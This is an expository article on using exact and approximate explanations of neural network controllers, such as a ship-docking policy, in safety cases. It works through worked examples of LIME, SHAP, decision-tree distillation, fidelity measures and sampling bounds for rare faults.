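# Exact and Approximate Explanations of Neural Network Controllers in Safety Cases

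## Learned controllers, explanations and safety cases

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that steers a machine by taking in its state, such as a ship's position and speed, and computing the next action. Researchers and companies have trained such networks for tasks such as docking ships and flying fighter aircraft. Anyone who wants to deploy one where a mistake could hurt people has to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The evidence may include an explanation of why the network acts as it does, in terms a person can follow. Most explanation methods are approximate. They fit a simpler model that imitates the network, and then describe the simpler model. Exact methods work from the network's own weights, so their explanations are true of the network itself, but they require more computation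 and their explanations tend to be harder to read.

An assessor who receives one of these explanations has to decide what follows from it, and a ship-docking controller shows why that is difficult. Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained the controller in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) describes a decision tree that imitates it. The tree runs alongside the network and reports, in real time, how much each input contributed to each thruster command. To test the imitation, the researchers also let the tree steer the ship. It hit something about 3% more often than the network did, counting any contact, even a gentle bump that a real harbour would tolerate. The two models differed most in the runs where the network failed, which are the runs an assessor most needs to understand. The researchers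 still concluded that such trees can be useful components of assurance for autonomous ships, and suggested that a disagreement between tree and network could trigger an alarm for a human overseer. The assessor therefore has a readable account of a model that usually behaves like the controller, but it is far from obvious how strongly that account supports the claim that the ship will not hit the quay.

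### The controller and the loop around it

A controller is the component that reads the state of a system and chooses its next action. Reinforcement learning researchers call the same thing a policy. In the notation of *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), the state at time $t$ is $x_t$, the policy is a function $\pi$, and the system moves according to some dynamics $f$:

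$$a_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t).$$

The closed loop is the controller together with the system it steers. Each action changes the next state, which is the network's next input, so a slightly wrong thruster command puts the ship in a slightly different place a second later, and the network then has to act from there. Safety requirements define a set of unsafe states, such as those in which the hull touches the quay. The safety question is whether the trajectory, the whole sequence of states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, ever enters that set, so a statement about a single action is at most part of the answer.

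The docking network reads nine numbers: two for the distance to the berth, one for the heading error, three for the ship's velocities, two for the nearest obstacle, and a flag for whether the ship has already hit something. It outputs five numbers, which set the forces and angles of three thrusters. The network learned the rule connecting inputs to outputs through reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes a reward function that scores each state, and an algorithm adjusts the network over many trials so that its actions collect more reward. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward function with large penalties for getting close to obstacles. These penalties also tended to keep the ship away from the berth, because the berth lies against the quay and the quay counts as an obstacle.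 A further reward for closing the distance to the berth corrected this, and training settled down after roughly 6 million interactions with the simulator.

Training produces 166,405 weights and biases for a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each. A reviewer of ordinary code can read a line, ask what the programmer meant by it and check whether it does that, but no single weight in the docking network corresponds to anything a programmer meant. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what AI systems can do after training, whereas classical safety engineering starts from a specification. They mainly have chatbots and AI agents in mind, and only part of their concern applies to a docking controller. The controller also lacks such a specification, but its nine inputs have physical meanings, and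 once its weights are frozen it always computes the same output from the same input.

Every claim about a controller is also limited to its operating domain, the range of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The docking network's domain is one harbour, approached from up to 400 metres away. Its training did not account for harbour speed limits or the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, so even a perfect explanation of the network would not support a claim about docking in traffic.

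Learned controllers now fly real aircraft. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing, had flown complex manoeuvres in one of its Gripen E fighters. Saab has also flown its own agents on the Gripen E for around two years and considers them ready for operational use, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). In July, the US military's research agency, DARPA (2026), reported flights of a modified F-16 controlled by an AI agent, with a pilot in the cockpit who can take over using a switch. The Gripen's software separates mission functions from flight-critical ones. This separation and the F-16's switch both limit the damage a network can do without requiring anyone to understand it. James Valpiani, who manages the American programme, conceded that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness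 of combat AI".

### ReLU networks

The docking network belongs to a family that suits exact analysis unusually well. A ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit") passes its input through a stack of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$, and replaces every negative result with zero. Starting from $z^{(0)} = x$,

$$z^{(i)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

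$$f(x) = W^{(L)} z^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)},$$

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. (This $f$ is the network, not the dynamics of the ship.) A hidden unit is on when its value is positive and off when it is zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is just a chain of multiplications and additions, and such a chain collapses into one linear function. The docking network adds a last step that squashes its five outputs into the range from −1 to 1. Everything before that step has this piecewise linear form.

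Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a toy network with two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, which is small enough to work through by hand:

$$z_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2),$$

$$z_3 = \max(0, z_1 + 3z_2), \qquad z_4 = \max(0, -z_1 + 2z_2),$$

$$y_1 = z_3, \qquad y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4.$$

At the input $(1, 0)$ all four hidden units are on and the outputs are 4 and −9. A little algebra shows that all four stay on for every input with $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 > 3x_2$, a wedge of the plane. On that wedge the network is exactly

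$$y_1 = 4x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad y_2 = -9x_1 + 7x_2.$$

At $(1, 0.5)$, outside the wedge, the fourth unit is off and the second output is −6. The formula that holds inside the wedge would give −5.5.

### Exact or approximate, local or global

An explanation is exact if it is true of every input it covers. The formula for $y_2$ is exact, although it covers only one wedge. An explanation is local if it covers one input and its surroundings, and global if it covers the whole operating domain. Exact and approximate explanations can each be local or global, though people new to exact methods can easily take "exact" to mean "everywhere".

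| | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | The linear constraints around one input within which the network provably keeps its decision | LIME, a simple model fitted to the network's outputs near one input |
| **Global** | The complete list of the network's linear regions, with the linear function for each | A decision tree that imitates the network over the whole operating domain |

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) presents the method in the top left cell. Given an input, the algorithm finds the equivalent of the wedge above and narrows it to the part where the network's decision stays the same. The result is certain for that patch of inputs, but somebody has to run the algorithm again for the neighbouring patch. The method in the bottom left cell avoids these repeated runs by listing every patch, which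 Woods and colleagues describe as generally infeasible even for small networks.

Among the approximate methods, LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") samples inputs near the one in question and fits a simple model to the network's outputs for them. The docking tree covers all inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to match the network at any particular point. It belongs partly in both the local and global rows, since the tree as a whole imitates the whole network while the contributions it reports to the operator concern one moment at a time. Gjærum and colleagues point out that local and global are the ends of a scale, as a method can explain a group of similar inputs together.

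### Explaining and verifying

An explanation gives the reason a network acted as it did, whereas verification checks whether a stated property always holds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define verification using a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and require $f(x)$ to satisfy the postcondition for every $x$ that satisfies the precondition. A verification tool may prove this, refute it by producing an input that breaks the property, or finish without an answer.

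The toy network shows how much verification and explanation can differ. Suppose the requirement is that $y_2$ must never exceed $y_1$. The hidden units $z_3$ and $z_4$ cannot be negative, so $y_1$ is at least zero and $y_2$ is at most zero, and the property holds for every input in the plane. This proof verifies the property completely but does not show what drove the output at $(1, 0)$. The wedge formula shows that near that input $y_1$ rises by 4 for each unit of $x_1$ and falls by 2 for each unit of $x_2$, but on its own it does not show what happens in the rest of the plane.

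Woods and colleagues give two reasons for wanting explanations even when a controller has been formally verified. Users will not necessarily trust a system on the strength of an outside guarantee alone, and explanations let people compare what the system does with what they expected and report any mismatch to its designers. Explanations may also reveal hazards that verification misses, because verification covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. For example, a reader who sees that a docking controller ignores the nearest obstacle while it turns may notice a hazard that nobody had listed. Explanation and verification also overlap, since a complete list of a network's linear regions can be used both to explain any decision and to check any property of the network's outputs region by region.

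### What a safety case is made of

Lee and colleagues break a safety case down into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test log or a proof. The argument is the rule that gets the reader from the evidence to the claim. An invented example for the docking ship could be as short as this:

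- Claim: from any start within 400 metres of the berth, the controller docks the ship without hitting anything.
- Argument: the test runs are a fair sample of the operating domain, so what holds in the runs holds in service.
- Evidence: logs of 1,000 simulated dockings from random starting points, none of them with a collision.

Even this simple example has a gap, because the claim covers *any* start and a thousand clean runs are good evidence only that collisions are rare. Assessors mostly look for such gaps, and most of them are in the middle line.

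If an engineer finds that the imitating tree always reduces thrust close to the quay, a safety case can use this as evidence about the ship only by adding the premise that the network does what the tree does. The docking study measured how well that premise holds, and it holds worst in the runs that end in a collision. An exact local explanation avoids that premise because it describes the network itself, but the argument must still assume that the inputs it covers are the ones that matter.

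### The dispute over imitations

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2025) argue most directly against imitations in the York paper, which they first presented under the same title at a conference at their university in June 2025. They write that a simplified copy of a network necessarily performs much worse than the original, that nothing guarantees it reflects how the original decides, and that one therefore cannot use it to guarantee the original's safety. The first claim looks overstated. The docking tree crashed only about 3% more often than its model, and a later tree by Gjærum and colleagues cut the average error in each command to around 2% of the thruster's range or less. The conclusion still holds, because even a very small average error does not limit the error at a particular input, such as one where the ship turns into the quay.

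People who rely on approximate explanations mostly do not claim a guarantee. Gjærum and colleagues say that their feature contributions are not a full explanation by themselves and offer them as one component of assurance. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, use an approximation algorithm to find which changes would have prevented a past failure. A good lead is useful for that purpose even if it sometimes turns out to be wrong. Others want explanations to have a larger role in assurance. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability a core safety function in British hospitals, while acknowledging that its use in formal assurance there is still limited and largely conceptual. *Explainable AI* (2026) presents explainability as a possible pathway to certification,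 compares it to structural inspection, and stresses rare, high-impact events such as mechanical failures. The York objection is strongest for rare events, so such an inspection should examine the network itself rather than a copy.

A controller can also be guaranteed to obey safety constraints without anyone explaining its network. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) does not argue against explanations, but it presents a controller whose last stage forces every output to satisfy the constraints, whatever the rest of the network computes. So far the method has been shown on double integrators, a textbook problem in which a force moves a point mass. This is much simpler than controlling a ship with three thrusters in a harbour, and the constraints must be known and written down in advance.

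Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend provable methods, which are resource-intensive, for safety-critical settings and approximate diagnosis for the rest. By that rule, a docking controller needs provable methods. The published standards do not settle which kind to use. They describe the outcomes they require but leave the choice of method open, as *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi et al., 2026) observes of the standards for automated driving.

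## How surrogate and local explanations are made

Approximate methods work by feeding a network inputs and recording its outputs, so the weights can stay secret. LIME and SHAP, probably the two best-known methods, use the recorded outputs to explain one decision at a time. Policy distillation uses them to train a simpler copy of the whole controller, such as the docking tree.

### LIME

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain why the docking network sent a particular command to a thruster, an engineer would:

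1. make several thousand altered copies of the input by changing its features at random;
2. run the network on every copy and record the command;
3. give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original;
4. fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and read off its coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation of the output at $x$ is the model $g$ that solves

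$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $G$ is the set of linear models, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is a simplified, readable description of that copy. $D$ measures distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights decrease with distance. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ features, which keeps the explanation short.

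The user chooses how to sample, how wide to make the kernel and how many features to allow, and each choice can change the explanation. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's toy network, for example, with $x_1$ fixed at 1, the second output rises with a slope of 4 as $x_2$ goes from 1/3 to 1, and then falls with a slope of −2. The true slope at the input $(1, 1.1)$ is therefore −2. A line fitted to samples spread evenly over $x_2$ from 1.0 to 1.2 has exactly that slope. If the samples are spread from 0.1 to 2.1 instead, the fitted slope is about +0.66, which has the wrong sign even though the fitting procedure worked as intended.

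In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyzed mathematically how LIME's standard software handles tabular data. They showed that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the software divides each feature's range into four bins and draws a bin for each feature independently, so the samples lose any correlation between features. For the docking ship, this would produce samples in which the ship is against the quay at full approach speed, and the network's commands in those states would affect the explanation.

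The standard kernel is also surprisingly wide for an explanation meant to be local. The software measures distance by counting the features that fall in a different bin from the original, and for $d$ features it sets the width to $\sqrt{0.75d}$. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the weights, a copy that differs from the original in every feature still gets a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51, against 1 for a copy that matches throughout. Narrowing the kernel doesn't easily fix this, because all the coefficients shrink to zero as the width does, and they can change sign along the way, as one did for a model of wine data. The number of bins also affects the coefficients. For one linear model, going from four bins to five made nearly all of them vanish.

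If an engineer limits the explanation to three of the docking network's nine inputs, it omits the other six whether or not the network uses them. So a reader can't infer that the network ignores obstacles just because the explanation leaves out the obstacle distance.

Because the sampling is random, people who evaluate LIME often check its stability, or whether repeated runs give the same coefficients. Stability is a poor guide to accuracy, because a linear model fitted to a curved surface can come out almost the same every time and still describe the surface badly. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network's predictions on eight standard datasets. Ordinary linear LIME scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for stability on all of them, but its $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation in the network's nearby outputs that the linear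 model reproduces, ranged from 0.89 down to 0.24.

LIME now has many variants, which Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey in *Which LIME should I trust?* Recent ones mostly change the fitted model or the sampling. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace LIME's linear model with a small decision tree whose splits are gradual. This raised $R^2$ on seven of eight datasets, in one case from 0.30 to 0.96, but $R^2$ fell from 0.87 to 0.71 on the eighth, and stability dropped to 0.82 on images of digits. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines tighter sampling with a curved model and reports smaller errors than LIME on every dataset tested. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from adversarial pairs, which are inputs chosen to lie close to where the decision changes.

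### SHAP

SHAP starts from a different question, namely how to divide one output among the features that produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the answer from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's average output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $F$ as the set of all features, feature $i$ receives

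$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the average output when feature $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could become known.

This example uses the toy network and assumes that both inputs average zero and that an unknown input takes its average value, which is one of the simplifications Lundberg and Lee describe. The second output is 0 at $(0,0)$, −9 at $(1,0)$, −1 at $(0,0.5)$ and −6 at $(1,0.5)$. To explain the −6, we average each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can become known. If $x_1$ comes first, it changes the output by −9 and $x_2$ then adds 3. If $x_2$ comes first, it changes the output by −1 and $x_1$ then changes it by −5. The averages are −7 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$,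 which add up to −6.

A SHAP value is a feature's share of the gap between the average output and the actual one, not a slope. Nobody could work out from the +1 that the output rises by 4 for each unit of $x_2$ at $(1,0.5)$, or that $x_2$ lowered the output in one order and raised it in the other. An operator who reads "obstacle distance: +1" next to a thruster command learns how the method divided up that command, but not what the ship would do if the obstacle were a metre closer.

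Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only this division has three properties they consider desirable. The shares must sum to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof applies to the exact formula, which software usually has to approximate. Nine inputs already give 512 subsets, each with its own average to estimate. Kernel SHAP, from the same paper, estimates the shares with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, but derives its kernel from the theory instead of using a rule of thumb. It also commonly assumes that features are independent, in which case it queries the network about the same impossible ships as LIME does.

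### Copying a whole controller

Policy distillation trains a simple model to act as the network would in any state. The name goes back to work by Rusu and colleagues in 2015, who were after smaller and faster networks. A decision tree is a popular choice of copy because anyone can follow the path from an input to an action. (A tree can even equal a ReLU network exactly, but that takes a construction from the weights.)

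Fitting a tree to recorded pairs of the network's states and actions is the obvious procedure, but it often goes wrong in a closed loop. Suppose the tree steers the ship and makes one small mistake. The ship is now somewhere the network would not have taken it, so the recordings contain nothing similar, and the tree's next action is also more likely to be wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, quote the standard bound on the effect of such errors. If the tree errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the network visits, its total cost over a run of $T$ steps can exceed the network's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. With 200 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and a cost of at most 1 per step, the excess could be as large as 40 out of a possible 200.

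VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by collecting examples where the tree itself goes. It works in rounds:

1. Run a controller and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
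3. Resample the data so that states where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the resampled data.

After the last round, the algorithm keeps the tree that did best in testing. The weight in step 3 is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network acts from then on, and $V(s)$ is the same total if the network chooses the first action too. In open water a wrong thruster command loses little and the weight is small. A few metres from the quay it is large, and the tree spends its limited number of splits there.

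Bastani and colleagues compared the reward of each tree with that of its network:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

On Atari Pong, a tree trained with the same collection procedure but without the cost weighting needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score. Three of the four trees lost no performance, and the fourth lost about 4%. These results are further evidence against the York researchers' claim that copies perform much worse than the originals.

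Harder tasks give the claim more support. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that trees limited to a size of 1,024 nearly matched their networks on cart-pole and several other simple tasks. But on half-cheetah the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and on a simulated two-legged walker it scored 1,815 against 3,917. VIPER's half-cheetah tree was much larger and copied a weaker network, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the size limit. On a lunar landing task the tree scored higher than its network, 233 against 149. The loss from imitation evidently depends on the task, the network and the size of the tree, and an assessor would have to measure it in each case.

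Bastani and colleagues wanted to use the tree as the controller because trees are much easier to verify than networks. For Atari Pong, they computed how far an input could move without changing the tree's action, which took under three seconds per input. Reluplex, then a leading verification tool for networks, needed between 12 and 649 seconds on four comparable inputs and ran out of time on the fifth. A proof about the tree is a proof about the controller only if the tree is the controller. In a simplified version of Pong, the tree played perfectly in testing, but a verification tool then found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which its paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, so the tree would have been a false description of it in this case.

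VIPER's extra data can also make its tree a worse explanation of the network. Li and colleagues point out that the tree visits some states that the network might never reach, and that these states still influence how the tree splits. Their own method uses only recordings of the network, and trains the tree to favor actions with a high long-run value instead of only copying the network's choice.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists successors to VIPER such as MoËT, which beats it on both reward and agreement with the network. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead explains actions through representative examples, on the grounds that VIPER scales poorly to continuous control and high-dimensional states. The half-cheetah result suggests that continuous control is possible, but the tree has 9,757 nodes, which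 is more than hardly anyone would want to read. *SPOT* (2025) drops imitation and optimises a tree directly as the controller, so there is no network to explain.

### Fidelity and reward

The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the probability that it makes the same decision as the network. For a network $\pi$, a copy $\hat\pi$ and a distribution $D$ over states,

$$\text{Fidelity}_D(\hat\pi, \pi) = P_{x \sim D}\bigl[\hat\pi(x) = \pi(x)\bigr].$$

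Researchers estimate it by counting agreements on a sample. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses 20,000 states held out from the training data. The definition suits controllers that pick from a list of actions. Continuous commands, such as thruster forces, almost never match exactly, so researchers report an average error or an $R^2$ for them instead, as with the docking tree.

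The subscript $D$ matters because a tree's fidelity depends on the distribution of states over which it is measured. A tree might agree with the docking network everywhere except within five metres of the quay, where it always disagrees. If the ship spends 1% of its time in that strip, the tree's fidelity is 99% over ordinary dockings but zero over states drawn from the strip alone. An assessor therefore needs to know the distribution to interpret a safety case's claim of "99% fidelity".

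Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward and fidelity separately. For the cart-pole task, they tested agreement on an evenly spaced grid of states. But every run begins with the pole almost upright, so a good controller seldom reaches many of those states. They suggest this is why fidelity and reward did not clearly correspond for some of their trees. On a car-racing game with images as input, trees copied the network's choices almost perfectly on held-out frames. But those frames were a random tenth of the same few recorded laps used for training, so many of them were probably nearly identical to training frames.

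A surrogate can earn the same reward as a network while making different decisions. In Dahlin and colleagues' mountain-car task, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, trees seven levels deep matched or slightly beat the network's reward, but deeper trees agreed with the network more often. On cart-pole, a tree with three yes-or-no tests earned the same perfect score as a network with 38,531 parameters. This result is good evidence that cart-pole is easy, but it gives little reason to think that the network uses those three tests to balance the pole.

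Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which a copy with nearly perfect fidelity to an expert earns no reward, while a copy with low fidelity earns almost the full reward. The expert walks left along a row of states and, at the second-to-last one, steps down to collect a reward of $T$. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert in every state but that one, so it misses the reward. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects $T - \alpha$ at the other end, where $\alpha$ is less than 1. Someone who wants a replacement controller should care about reward, but an explanation has to match the controller's decisions in the states that the safety claim is about.

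### What approximate explanations do well

The best argument for LIME and Kernel SHAP is that they work on any model that someone can query, including one whose supplier won't release the weights, and they still work if the developers replace the network with another kind of model. They can also be fast. In 2016 LIME, using 5,000 samples, took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, although explaining a prediction by a large image network took around ten minutes.

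Local explanations also help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy was only 57% on web pages about the same two subjects. The researchers then asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to strike out words in the explanations that looked irrelevant. Each worker spent a few minutes per round, and after three rounds the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

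In another experiment, 27 graduate students reviewed the decisions of a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies that had instead learned to detect snow. Ten of them trusted it at first, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately caused this fault by training the classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It affected nearly every prediction, so any handful of explanations would have exposed it. A fault confined to rare inputs would be much harder to catch this way. Still, when LIME's explanations point to a suspect feature, a developer can test it immediately by changing that feature and running the model again.

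## Why approximate explanations miss rare behaviour

A controller's fault, unlike the husky classifier's, may appear only in a tiny part of its operating domain. A surrogate can then agree with the network almost everywhere and still omit the fault the assessor needed to know about.

### A fault five centimetres wide

Consider an invented controller that reads a single number, the gap $x$ to the vehicle ahead, which ranges from 0 to 100 metres. It brakes whenever the score

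$$s(x) = 50 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 400\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-20) + 800\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-20.1) - 400\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-20.2)$$

is above 0, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. This is a ReLU network with four hidden units. Below 20 m the last three terms are zero, and above 20.2 m they cancel, so in both places the score is simply $50 - x$. In between they cut a notch. The score drops from 30 at 20 m to −10.1 at 20.1 m, and is back up to 29.8 at 20.2 m. On the way down it equals $8050 - 401x$, which reaches zero at about 20.075 m, and on the way up it equals $399x - 8030$, which reaches zero at about 20.125 m. Between those two gaps the car does not brake.

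The surrogate "brake below 50 m" differs from this network on 5.05 cm out of 100 m, so its fidelity is 99.95% if all gaps are equally likely. But anyone who relies on it will wrongly conclude that the car brakes at 20.1 m.

An engineer who builds a surrogate from recordings will probably end up with this surrogate. Suppose she draws 1,000 gaps at random, records the network's decisions and fits a decision tree. The chance that no sample falls in the strip is $(1 - 0.000505)^{1000}$, or about 60%. If none does, the tree matches every recording and its measured fidelity is 100%. The tree might miss the strip even if two or three samples fall in it, because a learner that requires at least five samples in each leaf (a common kind of setting) can't give them their own leaf. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong decision does more harm, but it can't weight a state that is missing from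 its data.

Local explanations do no better here. A line that LIME fits to gaps between 25 and 35 m has a slope of −1, which is exactly right, but LIME would give the same slope for a controller without the notch. With only one input, the SHAP value is the score minus the average score. The notch lowers the average by 0.04, so the SHAP value at 30 m is 20.04 instead of 20.

### How many samples would be enough

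If a fault occupies a share $p$ of the input distribution, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. To keep this below some small number $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

For a 95% chance of finding the braking fault, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $n$ is about 5,900. Raising the chance to 99.9% increases $n$ to about 13,700.

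Testers don't know $p$ in advance, so they usually solve the formula for it. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, a tester who has seen $n$ samples without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean samples the limit is 0.3%. On this road, that allows for a strip 30 cm wide, about six times the width of the real one. To lower the limit to one decision in a million, the tester needs three million clean samples.

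The rule assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, but real gaps are not uniformly distributed. If gaps in traffic often settle at around 20 m, a much larger share of decisions falls within the strip than its width suggests, so a test on uniform gaps would understate the risk.

With a single input, an engineer could be certain of finding the strip by testing every 5 cm, which takes about 2,000 queries. The docking network has nine inputs, and testing every combination at the same resolution would take $2000^9$ queries, or about $5 \times 10^{29}$. The number of random samples needed for a given $p$ doesn't grow with the number of inputs, but $p$ itself tends to shrink as inputs are added. For a fault that spans a twentieth of the range of each of nine inputs, $p$ is about two in a trillion.

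ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes the same difficulty in spaceflight. The standard way to test a trained network in that field is Monte Carlo simulation, which uses many simulated runs from random starting points. This method tends to miss edge cases and does not assess inputs between the tested points.

### From a disagreement rate to a failure rate

A safety claim is usually about whole runs, so an assessor needs to know how much a small disagreement per decision can matter over a run of $T$ steps. Let the network and the surrogate start from the same state and meet the same disturbances. As long as they choose the same actions, their runs are identical. So if the network's run ends in failure, either the surrogate's run fails too or the two chose differently at some step. The chance of at least one disagreement is no larger than the sum of the chances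 at each step. If $\varepsilon$ is the average disagreement rate along the network's runs, that sum is $T\varepsilon$, and therefore

$$P(\text{network fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{surrogate fails}) + T\varepsilon.$$

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound on total cost in the policy distillation work has the same origin. It has an extra factor of $T$ because a run that goes wrong early can add cost at every later step.

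The bound is tight in the braking example. Suppose a test car closes the gap from 100 m at a steady 20 m/s, and the controller decides ten times a second. The engineers log its commands without applying them, so the car doesn't slow down. Each run has 50 decisions, spaced 2 m apart, and the chance that one of them lands in the strip is 0.0505 divided by 2, or about 2.5%. The surrogate never misses a braking command, so the bound is $0 + 50 \times 0.000505$, which is also about 2.5%. A fidelity of 99.95% therefore allows a missed command in about one approach out of forty. A missed command may or may not lead to a crash. At this speed, a tenth of a second without brakes adds about 2 m to the stopping distance.

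### A verified surrogate for a team of drones

Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal tried, in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, to apply a safety result for a surrogate to the network it approximates. Their drones exchange messages while looking for three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid, and each drone's network picks one of five moves at every step. For a team of five, they trained decision trees with about 1,800 internal nodes per drone, which matched 97.9% of the networks' decisions on held-out states. They turned the trees into a probabilistic model and gave it to a model checker, a program that computes how likely an event is over all the runs the model allows. It computed a 0.3% probability of a collision within a 200-step episode, below the limit of 1%.

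The run-level bound gives $0.003 + 200 \times 0.021$, or about 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound places no constraint on the networks. Farooq and Iqbal, who derive it, call it vacuous. The bound is even looser for the whole team, because they measured fidelity one drone at a time, and a step can go differently if any of the five drones disagrees with its tree. The team's disagreement rate could therefore be as high as 10.5%. For the bound to show that the networks stay under the 1% limit, the disagreement rate would have to be below 0.007/200, or 0.0035%. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 86,000 states with no disagreements.

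The 0.3% is also an estimate, not a proven upper limit. The model checker handled two drones at a time, and the researchers added up the collision probabilities of all ten pairs. That method is sound, but the model of how the surrounding drones behave comes from 1,000 recorded runs. For seven drones, the researchers put the worst-case error from this step at 1.68 percentage points and say the total still stays well below the 1% limit. That can't be right, because an error of that size would exceed the limit by itself.

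Because the bound was no use, Farooq and Iqbal also ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them (±0.09 percentage points), which is good evidence that drones controlled by the networks collide in fewer than 1% of episodes when they start from random positions. The networks also did slightly better than the tree-based model at keeping the drones inside the grid and away from each other. Farooq and Iqbal say these differences are within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than the margin listed beside it, so the networks probably do differ slightly from the model, in this case by being safer.

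Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred with another drone within two cells, and the researchers think this is why the collision figures agree so well. But at a disagreement rate of 2.1%, with five drones and 200 steps, that is still as many as 1.5 disagreements per episode with another drone that close. Most of them must have been harmless, but no one could have known that from the fidelity figure alone.

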